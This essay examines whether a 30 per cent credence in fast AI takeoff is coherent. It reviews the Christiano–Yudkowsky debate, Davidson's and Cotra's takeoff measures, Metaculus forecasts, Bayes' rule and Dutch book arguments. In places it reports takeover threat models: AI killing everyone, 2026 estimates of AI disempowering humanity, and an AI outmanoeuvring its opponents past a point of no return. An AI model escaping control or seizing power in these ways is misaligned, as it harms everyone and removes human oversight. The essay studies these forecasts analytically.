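# Is a 30 per cent probability of fast AI takeoff a coherent credence? Estimating takeoff speed from thin evidence

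## Where the 30 per cent estimate came from

AI Impacts, a research group, roughly defines AI "takeoff" as the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Nobody has seen a takeoff, and the people who expect one disagree about how long it would last. Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback, has been the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff since 2018. He argued that year that world economic growth would speed up enormously for some years before AI transformed everything. He also gave a fast takeoff a probability of about 30 per cent.

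So the leading gradualist thought there was nearly one chance in three that gradualism was wrong. Even people who followed the debate closely missed this. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 history of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, the blog's author admits to having learned it only by talking to Christiano. Someone can sensibly defend a view while thinking it has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. It is less clear what that probability can mean for an event that has never happened and could happen only once, or how anyone could arrive at such a number.

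Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from an older idea about machines that improve themselves. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. AI research is itself a cognitive task, so if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each advance may bring the next one sooner, leading to a rapid acceleration called an intelligence explosion. People in the takeoff debate mostly accept that this could happen, but they disagree about how abrupt it would be and whether weaker systems would already have transformed the economy by the time it began.

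### From the 2008 debate to "Takeoff speeds"

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI takeoff on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades, building on each other's inventions, with no single moment at which the revolution happens. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made that version of gradualism less relevant. Christiano took over the case for a gradual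 takeoff, using some of Hanson's old arguments and several new ones.

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defined slow and fast takeoff with a test that could in principle be run on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if no complete four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. Other writers instead measure the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent, so even a slow takeoff would require much faster growth than today's. Christiano expected the gap between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI to last years, with the world in upheaval throughout.

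Christiano's core argument in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a companion post to the essay, has two premises: a cruder version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact as a finished one. If both are true, the cruder version comes first and causes much of the transformation. He thought this reasoning had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

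The objection Christiano rated highest came from evolution. Humans seem to differ only modestly from chimpanzees in biology, yet they can do vastly more. If the cruder AGI compared to the finished one as a chimp does to a human, it would be nearly useless, and takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimps for science or technology, so the jump came in abilities that nothing had been optimising. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness all along, so he expected it to grow more steadily.

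He considered several other arguments for fast takeoff, including that AGI depends on some undiscovered "secret sauce" and that AI will improve itself, and found none of them convincing. But he did not feel he understood the fast-takeoff view, and suspected that he had missed its real arguments or stated them badly. This probably explains some of the 30 per cent. Someone who has answered every argument he knows of, but sees that informed people still disagree, has a reason to leave some probability for arguments he has not understood.

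### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, first with a running commentary on the essay and then in a live text conversation with Christiano. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), the two have trouble agreeing even on what each of them predicts.

Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone, more or less at once. If what the AI then does with the solar system counts as economic output, the first one-year doubling comes with no four-year doubling before it, a conclusion he considered "massively overdetermined". He gave little weight to precursors, pointing out that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew slightly more slowly. He made the same point about self-improvement using nuclear fission. A reaction dies away if each fission triggers 0.999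 more on average, but grows without limit at 1.001, so a tiny difference in a reactor's design produces a huge difference in its behaviour. He also doubted that intermediate AI would affect GDP at all, because regulators and bureaucracies would keep it from driving cars or building houses.

Christiano pictured AI becoming gradually more useful until people and AI together advanced AI research twice as fast as people had alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. This is also runaway growth, but it starts at a human pace. He saw no reason why AI would overtake human researchers only once its capability was doubling every ten seconds, rather than earlier, when a doubling took a year.

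He also described conditions under which he would be wrong. His prediction would fail if some human gatekeeper held up the research process so badly that its total output never doubled. He thought a hard takeoff (an abrupt one) "very likely" if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and then one day changed their minds. Part of the 30 per cent therefore covers worlds where something holds back progress for a while and is then removed.

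Christiano gave the figures in online comments around these exchanges, after a reader objected to how confident his model's predictions were. He replied that he was at about 30 per cent on fast takeoff, and at perhaps 10–20 per cent on "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines", and asked whether that counted as a high level of confidence. He was not sure he could spread his probability in any way that felt less confident, because the future could be crazy in many particular ways and each would have to get a low probability. He gave roughly the same 10–20 per cent each to no singularity, to rapid growth with only moderate automation of thinking, and to a single dominant power that stops economic growth before four-year doublings begin.

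This is a fair answer to the charge of overconfidence, and it shows that Christiano had compared the 30 per cent with his other estimates. But it does not explain where the figure came from, and he offered no calculation deriving it from the arguments about chimps and nuclear weapons.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, had thought Christiano was far more certain. When Christiano pointed out that the 30 per cent was in the original essay, Kokotajlo wrote that he had missed or forgotten it, that they disagreed much less than he had thought, and that his own figure was more like 70 per cent. He later clarified that the 70 was for takeoff speed in an intuitive sense, and that on Christiano's test of output doublings he would say about 85. He credited the difference to an argument by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, that a slow takeoff needs many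 things to go right together. Someone has to build AI capable enough to double the economy, businesses have to deploy it widely, regulators have to let them, and nobody can build anything much stronger for four years. Bensinger guessed that Yudkowsky would put slow takeoff at far less than 30 per cent. Another commenter guessed Yudkowsky's probabilities as 5 per cent for a soft takeoff, 80 per cent for a hard one, and 15 per cent for something else.

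Kokotajlo also argued that if transformative AI was less than ten years off, there would hardly be time for the economy to double over four years first, so anyone who believed in short timelines should doubt slow takeoff. Christiano largely agreed. If AI did arrive that soon, he too expected things to go very fast, with a median of perhaps a year and very likely more than two months, and without time for broad economic effects. But he did not think the case for such short timelines was strong enough to support a probability of 20 per cent or more. His 30 per cent for fast takeoff therefore depended on his views about both when and how AI would arrive.

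### What Christiano said in November 2026

Christiano's view on timing has changed a great deal. In Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk that AI systems would take over and disempower humanity in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, and recently joined OpenAI's board, but he gave these figures as a private citizen. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover within three years at close to 50 per cent if the AI companies take no proactive steps.

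Hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month were part of what moved him, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His main short-term worry is the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth".

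The one-in-three and the old 30 per cent are probabilities of different events, so the newer figure is not a small upward revision of the older one. The 2018 event concerns the order in which two rates of economic growth appear, and it has no deadline; it could happen in 2030 or in 2090. The 2026 event is reaching a level of capability by a deadline, on the condition that nobody slows down. Either can happen without the other. If superintelligence arrives in 2045 after a decade of extraordinary growth, the 2026 event has not happened, and takeoff was slow. If it arrives in the summer of 2027 but needs so long to build factories and power stations that output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, takeoff is still slow by the 2018 test, even if it felt fast. The remark about smoothness seems to be about whether the world could get through so quick a change without serious trouble,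 so it does not settle the matter either.

Still, the two events are related. Christiano agreed in 2021 that an early arrival leaves little room for a four-year doubling of world output, which would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, and current growth is far slower. Someone who once doubted that powerful AI within ten years had a 20 per cent chance, and who now gives superintelligence within one year a one-in-three chance, should think fast takeoff more likely than he used to, unless he has also changed his mind about something else. The two figures don't determine how much more likely. Kokotajlo was still debating takeoff with the researcher Ege Erdil in 2026.

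### Credences, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Christiano's credence in fast takeoff was about 0.3. For working out how a credence should move, odds are handier. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so 30 per cent is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

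new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here is an example with invented numbers. A traveller on her way to the station thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the evening train is cancelled, which is odds of 1 to 4. She finds the platform empty. The platform is empty 60 per cent of the time when the train is cancelled, because other passengers have heard the news, and 15 per cent of the time when it is running. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4. Multiplying her odds by 4 gives 4 to 4, so her credence in a cancellation rises to 50 per cent.

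Counting evenings gives the same result. Out of 100 evenings, the train is cancelled on 20, and the platform is empty on 12 of those. The train runs on the other 80, and the platform is empty on 12 of those as well. So the train is cancelled on 12 of the 24 evenings when the platform is empty. If an empty platform were equally likely whether or not the train was cancelled, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and she would have learned nothing about the train, however striking the empty platform seemed.

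The same arithmetic can measure how far apart two people's estimates are. On the test of output doublings, Christiano's 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7 and Kokotajlo's 85 per cent is odds of 17 to 3. Moving from one to the other requires a likelihood ratio of about 13. That is a large gap, but three or four independent pieces of evidence would close it if each were twice as probable given fast takeoff as given slow. The two men may also read the evidence alike but have started from different prior odds, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

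People who object to the 30 per cent may mean different things. They may suspect that it is incoherent, meaning that it breaks the rules of probability when combined with Christiano's other credences. If he had given fast takeoff 30 per cent and its negation 80 per cent, for example, anyone could spot the error without knowing anything about AI. But a coherent credence can still be unreasonable. A traveller who dreamed of a derailment could coherently be 99 per cent sure that her train will derail, but a dream is poor evidence about trains. Whether 30 per cent is reasonable depends on the evidence from technology, growth and evolution, which is mostly what Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about in 2021.

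Christiano is calibrated at 30 per cent if about 30 per cent of the things to which he gives that probability happen. Takeoff alone cannot show this, because it is a single event and a 30 per cent forecast is compatible with either outcome. His and other people's forecasts on other questions can help a little. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, by a little. These results are a reason to distrust slow forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but they are weaker evidence about the 30 per cent, because a forecaster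 can be badly wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right about whether a four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling.

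## Which event the probability is about

Kokotajlo went from 70 to 85 per cent when he switched to Christiano's test, although he had learned nothing new about AI. The change of definition alone moved him as far as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 would have. The mismatch in definitions had also hidden part of his disagreement with Christiano, who gave 30 per cent. They seemed to be 40 points apart, but on the same event they were 55 points apart.

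A 30 per cent chance of rain means little until the forecaster says where and by when. A 30 per cent chance of "fast takeoff" is even less clear, because people who use the phrase also disagree about what has to go fast.

### The 2018 test

The two doublings in Christiano's test correspond to growth of about 19 and 100 per cent a year. At today's rate, the world economy grows about 13 per cent in four years. American figures show no sign of such an acceleration yet. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS puts growth in US labour productivity at 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 per cent in the 2010s. It says the rise looks more like the result of firms shedding surplus workers than of new technology.

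The two intervals must not overlap. If output doubles in a single year, it has normally also doubled over any four-year interval that contains that year, so with overlaps allowed almost every fast takeoff would count as slow. AI Impacts therefore requires the longer doubling to be complete before the shorter one begins. Here are three invented paths for world output, starting from 100:

| Illustrative path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Result |
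|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 100 | 119 | 141 | 168 | 200 | 400 | Slow |
| Near miss | 100 | 108 | 122 | 146 | 190 | 385 | Fast |
| Abrupt | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 | 113 | 10,000 | Fast |

To people living through it, the near miss would feel much more like the gradual path than the abrupt one, but it has the same label as the abrupt one. This affects how we should read Christiano's number. In a later comment on the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his probability of fast takeoff from 30 per cent to 40–50 per cent. But he now placed almost all of it in worlds close to the boundary, and his probability for the most abrupt scenarios had kept falling, to under 10 per cent. Someone who saw only the total would think he had moved towards Yudkowsky.

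Christiano also roughly located the boundary between slow and fast takeoff. Suppose that AI output adds to human output and triples every year. The economy's first one-year doubling then starts when AI output equals human output. Over the preceding four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to that level, which together with ordinary growth had already doubled the economy, so takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only about half of human output. The economy has then grown by about two-thirds in the preceding four years, so takeoff is fast. Christiano expected takeoff to be slower in the real economy than in this model, because people and AI make each other more productive and because computers take time to build.

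Other futures count as neither slow nor fast takeoff under this test. If growth peaks at 10 per cent a year, for example, output never doubles within four years. Christiano gave "no singularity at all" a probability of 10–20 per cent, so his probability of slow takeoff was presumably less than the 70 per cent that people tend to infer from his 30 per cent for fast takeoff.

If humanity loses control first, it is harder to say whether the takeoff was fast, because the answer depends on what counts as output. Yudkowsky's near-certainty of a fast takeoff depended on counting what the AI does with the solar system as output. If output means goods and services for people, it drops to zero when everyone dies and never doubles, so the same view makes a fast takeoff very improbable.

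A war could also make every later takeoff count as slow. If it halved world output and rebuilding restored it within four years, the recovery would be a complete four-year doubling that AI did nothing to cause. Tom Davidson, who studied takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, excludes such recoveries from his growth measure in his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023).

Davidson interprets the idea behind the test as the ratio between one doubling time and the next. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In his example, successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years. The drop from 8 to 2 is a ratio of 4, which is fast by his rule. The same path is slow by Christiano's wording, because the two-year doubling falls within a four-year interval that ends before the one-year doubling begins. Davidson's best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios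 slightly below 2. Even a careful paraphrase of the test can therefore change the answer for a quite likely future.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. This is a capability takeoff, because it concerns what the systems can do and not what the economy produces. Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff, with a few years between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI, would be roughly moderate by Bostrom's definition. Someone could give 30 per cent to fast takeoff in Christiano's sense and 2 per cent in Bostrom's without contradiction.

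Both end points of this definition are vague. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls them "very slippery" and points out that people who expect AGI soonest tend to use a weaker definition of AGI, which makes their takeoffs look longer. Suppose two forecasters both expect an AI that can do most office work in 2027, one that can do all intellectual work in 2029, and superintelligence in 2030. If one calls the 2027 system AGI and the other calls the 2029 system AGI, the first will report a three-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff, although they agree about every event.

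Davidson's best guess is that this transition would take less than a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower", mainly because AGI would supply an enormous amount of labour for AI research.

### Davidson's two clocks

Davidson's main estimates use an earlier starting point. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his 2023 account of the findings, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by pay, so the 20 per cent means tasks that earn a fifth of the pay for all cognitive work. AI could "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation, even if nobody has done it yet. The end point also requires enough computing power to replace everyone doing the work.

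He then tried a second clock, which runs from AI that could automate 20 per cent of AI research to AI that could automate all of it. These are his probabilities, given that AGI arrives by 2100:

| Takeoff shorter than | Clock on the whole economy | Clock on AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson's probability of a takeoff in under one year falls from 25 per cent when measured across the whole economy to 10 per cent when measured in AI research, although both columns describe the same possible futures. He expects AI to take over AI research before most other work, partly because there is so much computer code to learn from and partly because AI researchers will automate their own jobs first. By the time AI could do a fifth of the whole economy's cognitive work, it would already be speeding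 up its own development, so measuring from that point leaves out some of the slow early part of takeoff.

*Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page of a simulation that draws its inputs at random from Davidson's beliefs, shows the size of the effect. The median date for automating 20 per cent of AI research comes about a year and a half before the median date for 20 per cent of the economy, but the two finishing dates are less than half a year apart. The median takeoff lasts 4.3 years when measured by the automation of AI research and 2.9 years when measured by the automation of the economy. By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow in 74 per cent of cases, so at most 26 per cent are fast. Of these figures, only the 26 per cent can properly be compared with Christiano's 30 per cent, and the two are close.

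Davidson's chance of a takeoff under one year would rise from 25 to 40 per cent if training AGI took about 100,000 times less computation than his median estimate. Changing which period counts as takeoff shifted the probability by the same 15 points.

None of these short takeoffs needs a sudden jump. Davidson gave only about 6 per cent to a substantial discontinuity around the human level, meaning that more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace would arrive at once. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, compares fast but continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. People who ask whether takeoff will be "gradual" may be asking about jumps or about duration, and Davidson gives very different answers to those two questions.

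### Progress in physical technology

Cotra, who also works on AI forecasting, prefers to measure what AI does to the physical world. She takes the average pace of progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work in these fields by some time in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old pace the fields would make in each calendar year after that.

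Cotra describes a fast view, in which AI speeds up AI research until the systems are vastly superhuman, within months. Physical technology hardly changes during those months, then gains centuries' worth of progress in months, weeks or even days. She also describes a slow view, in which the feedback needs robots and factories as well as software, so physical progress picks up before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking, and the world becomes unrecognisable over some years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science might speed research up modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

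This measure has the advantage of covering people who expect no takeoff, whom Christiano's test classifies as neither slow nor fast. However, Cotra sets no threshold, so forecasters who want to assign a probability must choose one, such as ten years of progress in a single calendar year.

Under her measure, the same future can also look smooth to some observers and abrupt to others. In a note to the post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she explains that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She chose to measure physical technology because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies.

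### Given what, and by when

Davidson's 25 per cent is the probability of a takeoff in under one year, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. An unconditional estimate also has to allow for AGI not arriving by then. His simulation gives an 89 per cent probability of full automation of the economy before 2100. If we use that as a stand-in for the probability of AGI by 2100, the unconditional probability is 0.25 × 0.89, or about 22 per cent. A sceptic who accepted Davidson's 25 per cent but gave AGI by 2100 only an even chance would get 12.5 per cent.

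Two forecasts from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, show how easy it is to overlook a deadline. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) uses Christiano's own wording of his test, and in early 2025 the 221 forecasters gave slow takeoff 57 per cent. In *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, WilliamKiely (2020) asked whether such an interval would occur at all before 2050, and in October 2025 the forecasters gave it 43 per cent.

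A one-year doubling before 2050 would nearly always produce a four-year doubling too, so the 43 per cent must include both fast and slow takeoffs. Unless the two crowds disagree, the 57 per cent can't be the probability of a slow takeoff by 2050, because it is higher than 43 per cent. It makes more sense as the probability that takeoff is slow if it happens. The two forecasts would then imply roughly 25 per cent for a slow takeoff by 2050 and 18 per cent for a fast one.

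Many estimates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, from November 2026, is conditional on this. To remove the condition, he would need a probability that developers do slow down and a probability of superintelligence if they do. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 per cent chance of no slowdown, and that a slowdown would cut the chance of superintelligence within the year to 5 per cent. The unconditional probability is then 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 22 per cent, so a newspaper that reported one in three without the condition would overstate it by about half.

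The probability of fast takeoff also depends on when AGI arrives. Davidson argues that the easier AGI is to build, the smaller the gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it, and so the quicker the takeoff. Suppose someone gives early AGI a 40 per cent chance. She puts the probability of fast takeoff at 50 per cent if AGI comes early and about 17 per cent if it comes late. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.17, or about 30 per cent. If she then becomes sure that AGI is coming early, she should raise it to 50 per cent, even though she hasn't changed her mind about takeoff in either case.

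### Superintelligence in a flat economy

A good test of these definitions is a case in which a company builds superintelligence in 2029 but world output keeps growing at 3 per cent until 2037. This could happen if governments kept AI out of the industries where it would matter. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises this possibility for housing and medicine, and argues that very strong AI tools that don't make everybody rich should have their own term.

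Under Bostrom's definition, this takeoff is over by 2029 and may have been extremely fast. Under Christiano's, it has not begun by 2037. It will probably be slow if governments relax the restrictions industry by industry, and probably fast if the restrictions all collapse at once. Under Davidson's, takeoff also ends around 2029, unless a legal ban on AI doing a task means that it cannot "readily" do it, which his definition doesn't settle. Under Cotra's, the answer depends on whether anyone lets the superintelligence use laboratories and factories.

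A delay like this is plausible. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), 63 forecasters estimated the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25 per cent higher than in every earlier year. Their median was about four years after AGI, and the middle half of the forecast ran from a year and a half before AGI to 15 years after.

Output could also stay low because thought cannot replace physical inputs, such as the bricks in a house. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed.

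The way statisticians measure output can also hide a takeoff. Suppose, again for illustration, that people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't, and that statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of both. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55 per cent of what it did, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, the same income buys 2.0 times as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do changes measured output by only about a tenth. Christiano similarly conceded in his later comment that it was fairly likely takeoff would be fast on some measures of output and slow on other plausible ones, depending mostly on how one values AI research against other intellectual work.

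Kokotajlo made a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come years before or after growth speeds up. In one of his examples, businesses take years to deploy each new system. Impressive products and visible progress give the public plenty of warning, but growth leaps from 3 to 300 per cent when the delayed effects arrive, so the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the big computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy at once, and output doubles over four years first. This takeoff counts as slow by the same test, although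 people have already lost control by then.

Kokotajlo concluded that takeoff should be defined by the things that matter, such as how much warning people get and how many groups have powerful AI. He accepted that this definition lacks precise criteria, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to state a probability. Christiano's test has a big advantage here, because two people who disagree can look up the answer as long as someone still publishes the statistics. But it measures the economy, so a person planning safety research should probably want a separate estimate of how quickly the AI systems themselves improve.

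### A checklist for takeoff questions

A takeoff question is ready for a probability when it settles the following points:

- What has to change quickly: world output, what AI can do, or physical technology. For output, the question should name the statistical series.
- Where the clock starts and stops, with thresholds that two people who disagree would apply in the same way.
- Whether AI must actually be doing the work, or only be able to do it.
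- Whether intervals may overlap, and whether recovery from a war or a slump counts as growth.
- What the answer is if the threshold is never reached, if people lose control first, or if nobody is left to collect statistics.
- The deadline, or a plain statement that there isn't one.
- Any conditions, such as AGI by 2100 or no deliberate slowdown, and how probable the forecaster thinks they are.

Christiano's question can be reworded to pass, for example as "If world output doubles within one year at some point before 2100, counting only goods and services for people and only growth above the previous peak, will that year begin before any four-year doubling is complete?" Someone who gives a 30 per cent probability to such a fast takeoff by 2100 and 15 per cent to no one-year doubling by then should answer 0.30 divided by 0.85, or about 35 per cent.

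## What makes a credence coherent

Once "fast takeoff" has a fixed definition, we can compare someone's probability for it with her other probabilities. Three rules, the axioms of probability, govern the comparison:

- No claim has a probability below 0.
- A claim that is bound to be true, such as "takeoff will be fast or it won't", has a probability of 1.
- If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

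Exactly one of fast takeoff and its negation must be true, so their probabilities have to add up to 1. The axioms of probability also imply that a claim can't be more probable than another claim it entails. A fast takeoff includes a year in which world output doubles, so someone who gives fast takeoff 30 per cent must give at least 30 per cent to output ever doubling within a year.

A credence of 30 per cent in fast takeoff can't break these rules by itself, because anyone who holds it can give the negation 70 per cent. A single credence can be incoherent only if it is below 0 or above 1, or if the claim is bound to be true or bound to be false. So a critic who calls Christiano's 30 per cent incoherent has to name another of his credences that conflicts with it.

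### The argument from bets

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked in passing that a clever bettor could exploit anyone whose degrees of belief broke the rules of probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti worked out the idea in the 1930s. He equated a person's credence in a claim with the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true.

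Suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a credence of 0.3 and its negation 0.8, and will buy or sell $1 bets at matching prices. She will pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if fast takeoff happens, and 80 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends $1.10, gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.6, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that guarantees one side a loss is a Dutch book, and de Finetti called credences coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

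The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the two theorems that connect this idea with the axioms. The first is that anyone whose prices break the axioms is open to a Dutch book. The second, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, is that anyone whose prices obey the axioms is safe from one, at least for a finite number of ordinary bets.

This is weak as financial advice, because she can refuse to bet or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit her. A careless bookmaker might take the wrong side of both bets and give her a guaranteed 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that this possibility yields a parallel "Czech Book" argument for breaking the axioms. He repaired the original argument by assuming that people accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider exactly fair. A coherent person would then also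 take a free 10 cents, so the incoherent person has no advantage and is still exposed to the loss.

Ramsey and de Finetti both thought of incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and this seems the better way to understand the argument. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, and she can see that. But when she prices them separately, her prices add up to $1.10. She has put two values on the same thing, which is a mistake even if nobody ever offers her a bet.

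De Finetti's approach also allows a probability for an event that can happen only once, such as AI takeoff. According to *On the Logical Structure of de Finetti's Notion of Event*, he held that probability doesn't need repetition, only an uncertain person with coherent degrees of belief. If a probability had to be a long-run frequency, a 30 per cent probability of fast takeoff would have no meaning, because nobody can repeat takeoff.

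### The argument from accuracy

Some philosophers dislike resting a rule about belief on money. In 1998 James M. Joyce argued for the axioms from accuracy alone. A credence in a true claim is more accurate the closer it is to 1, and a credence in a false claim is more accurate the closer it is to 0. The most popular measure is the Brier score, which takes the gap between each credence and the truth, squares it, and adds up the squares. Lower is better. Here are the scores for three pairs of credences in fast takeoff and its negation:

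| Credences | Score if takeoff is fast | Score if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.80 | 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.130 | 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.130 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.980 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.180 |

Credences of 0.25 in fast takeoff and 0.75 in its negation have a total squared error 0.005 lower than credences of 0.30 and 0.80, whether or not takeoff is fast. So a person with the incoherent pair can already know, without learning anything about AI, that a particular coherent pair is more accurate.

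A credence in fast takeoff and a credence in its negation can be plotted as a point, with one credence on each axis. The coherent pairs lie on the straight line between (1, 0), where takeoff is fast, and (0, 1), where it is not. The Brier score is the squared distance from the plotted point to whichever of these ends is actual. The point (0.30, 0.80) lies off the line. Subtracting 0.05 from each credence gives the nearest point on the line, (0.25, 0.75), which is closer to both ends and so has a lower Brier score whether or not takeoff is fast.

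As the third row shows, the obvious correction of keeping the 0.30 and cutting the 0.80 to 0.70 does worse than the incoherent pair if takeoff isn't fast. Only coherent pairs that give fast takeoff a probability between about 24.8 and 25.5 per cent beat the incoherent pair whether or not takeoff is fast. Even so, if the 0.30 came from careful thought about AI and the 0.80 from a slip, she should keep the 0.30 rather than move to 25 per cent.

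The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general result that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better however things turn out, while no set scores better than a coherent one in every possible outcome. The result holds for the Brier score and any other continuous measure that is strictly proper, meaning that a person with coherent credences always expects her own credences to score best.

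This way of measuring accuracy is open to dispute, because the guaranteed improvement disappears if we add up the plain gaps without squaring them. Credences of 0.30 and 0.80 then score 1.5 if takeoff is fast and 0.5 if it isn't, and so do 0.25 and 0.75. But plain gaps are a poor measure because they reward false certainty. Someone who believed fast takeoff was 30 per cent likely would expect the best score from reporting 0 per cent.

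The philosopher Ben Levinstein raised a harder problem: how much a question matters can depend on its answer. Being right about takeoff speed may matter far more if takeoff is fast. If a question's weight can change with its answer, the measure of accuracy is no longer strictly proper and the argument from accuracy fails. Still, the argument from bets has different weak points, and both arguments support the same rules.

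### Bets that nobody could collect

If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on a bet about takeoff, and if AI makes everyone very rich, the winner may not care about $100. De Finetti's fair prices might therefore seem meaningless here.

One way round this is to pay in advance. Ignoring interest, someone who gives fast takeoff 30 per cent should be willing to take $70 today and promise to pay $100 if takeoff is not fast. The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky in 2017, on the end of the world rather than on takeoff speed. Under the terms given in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

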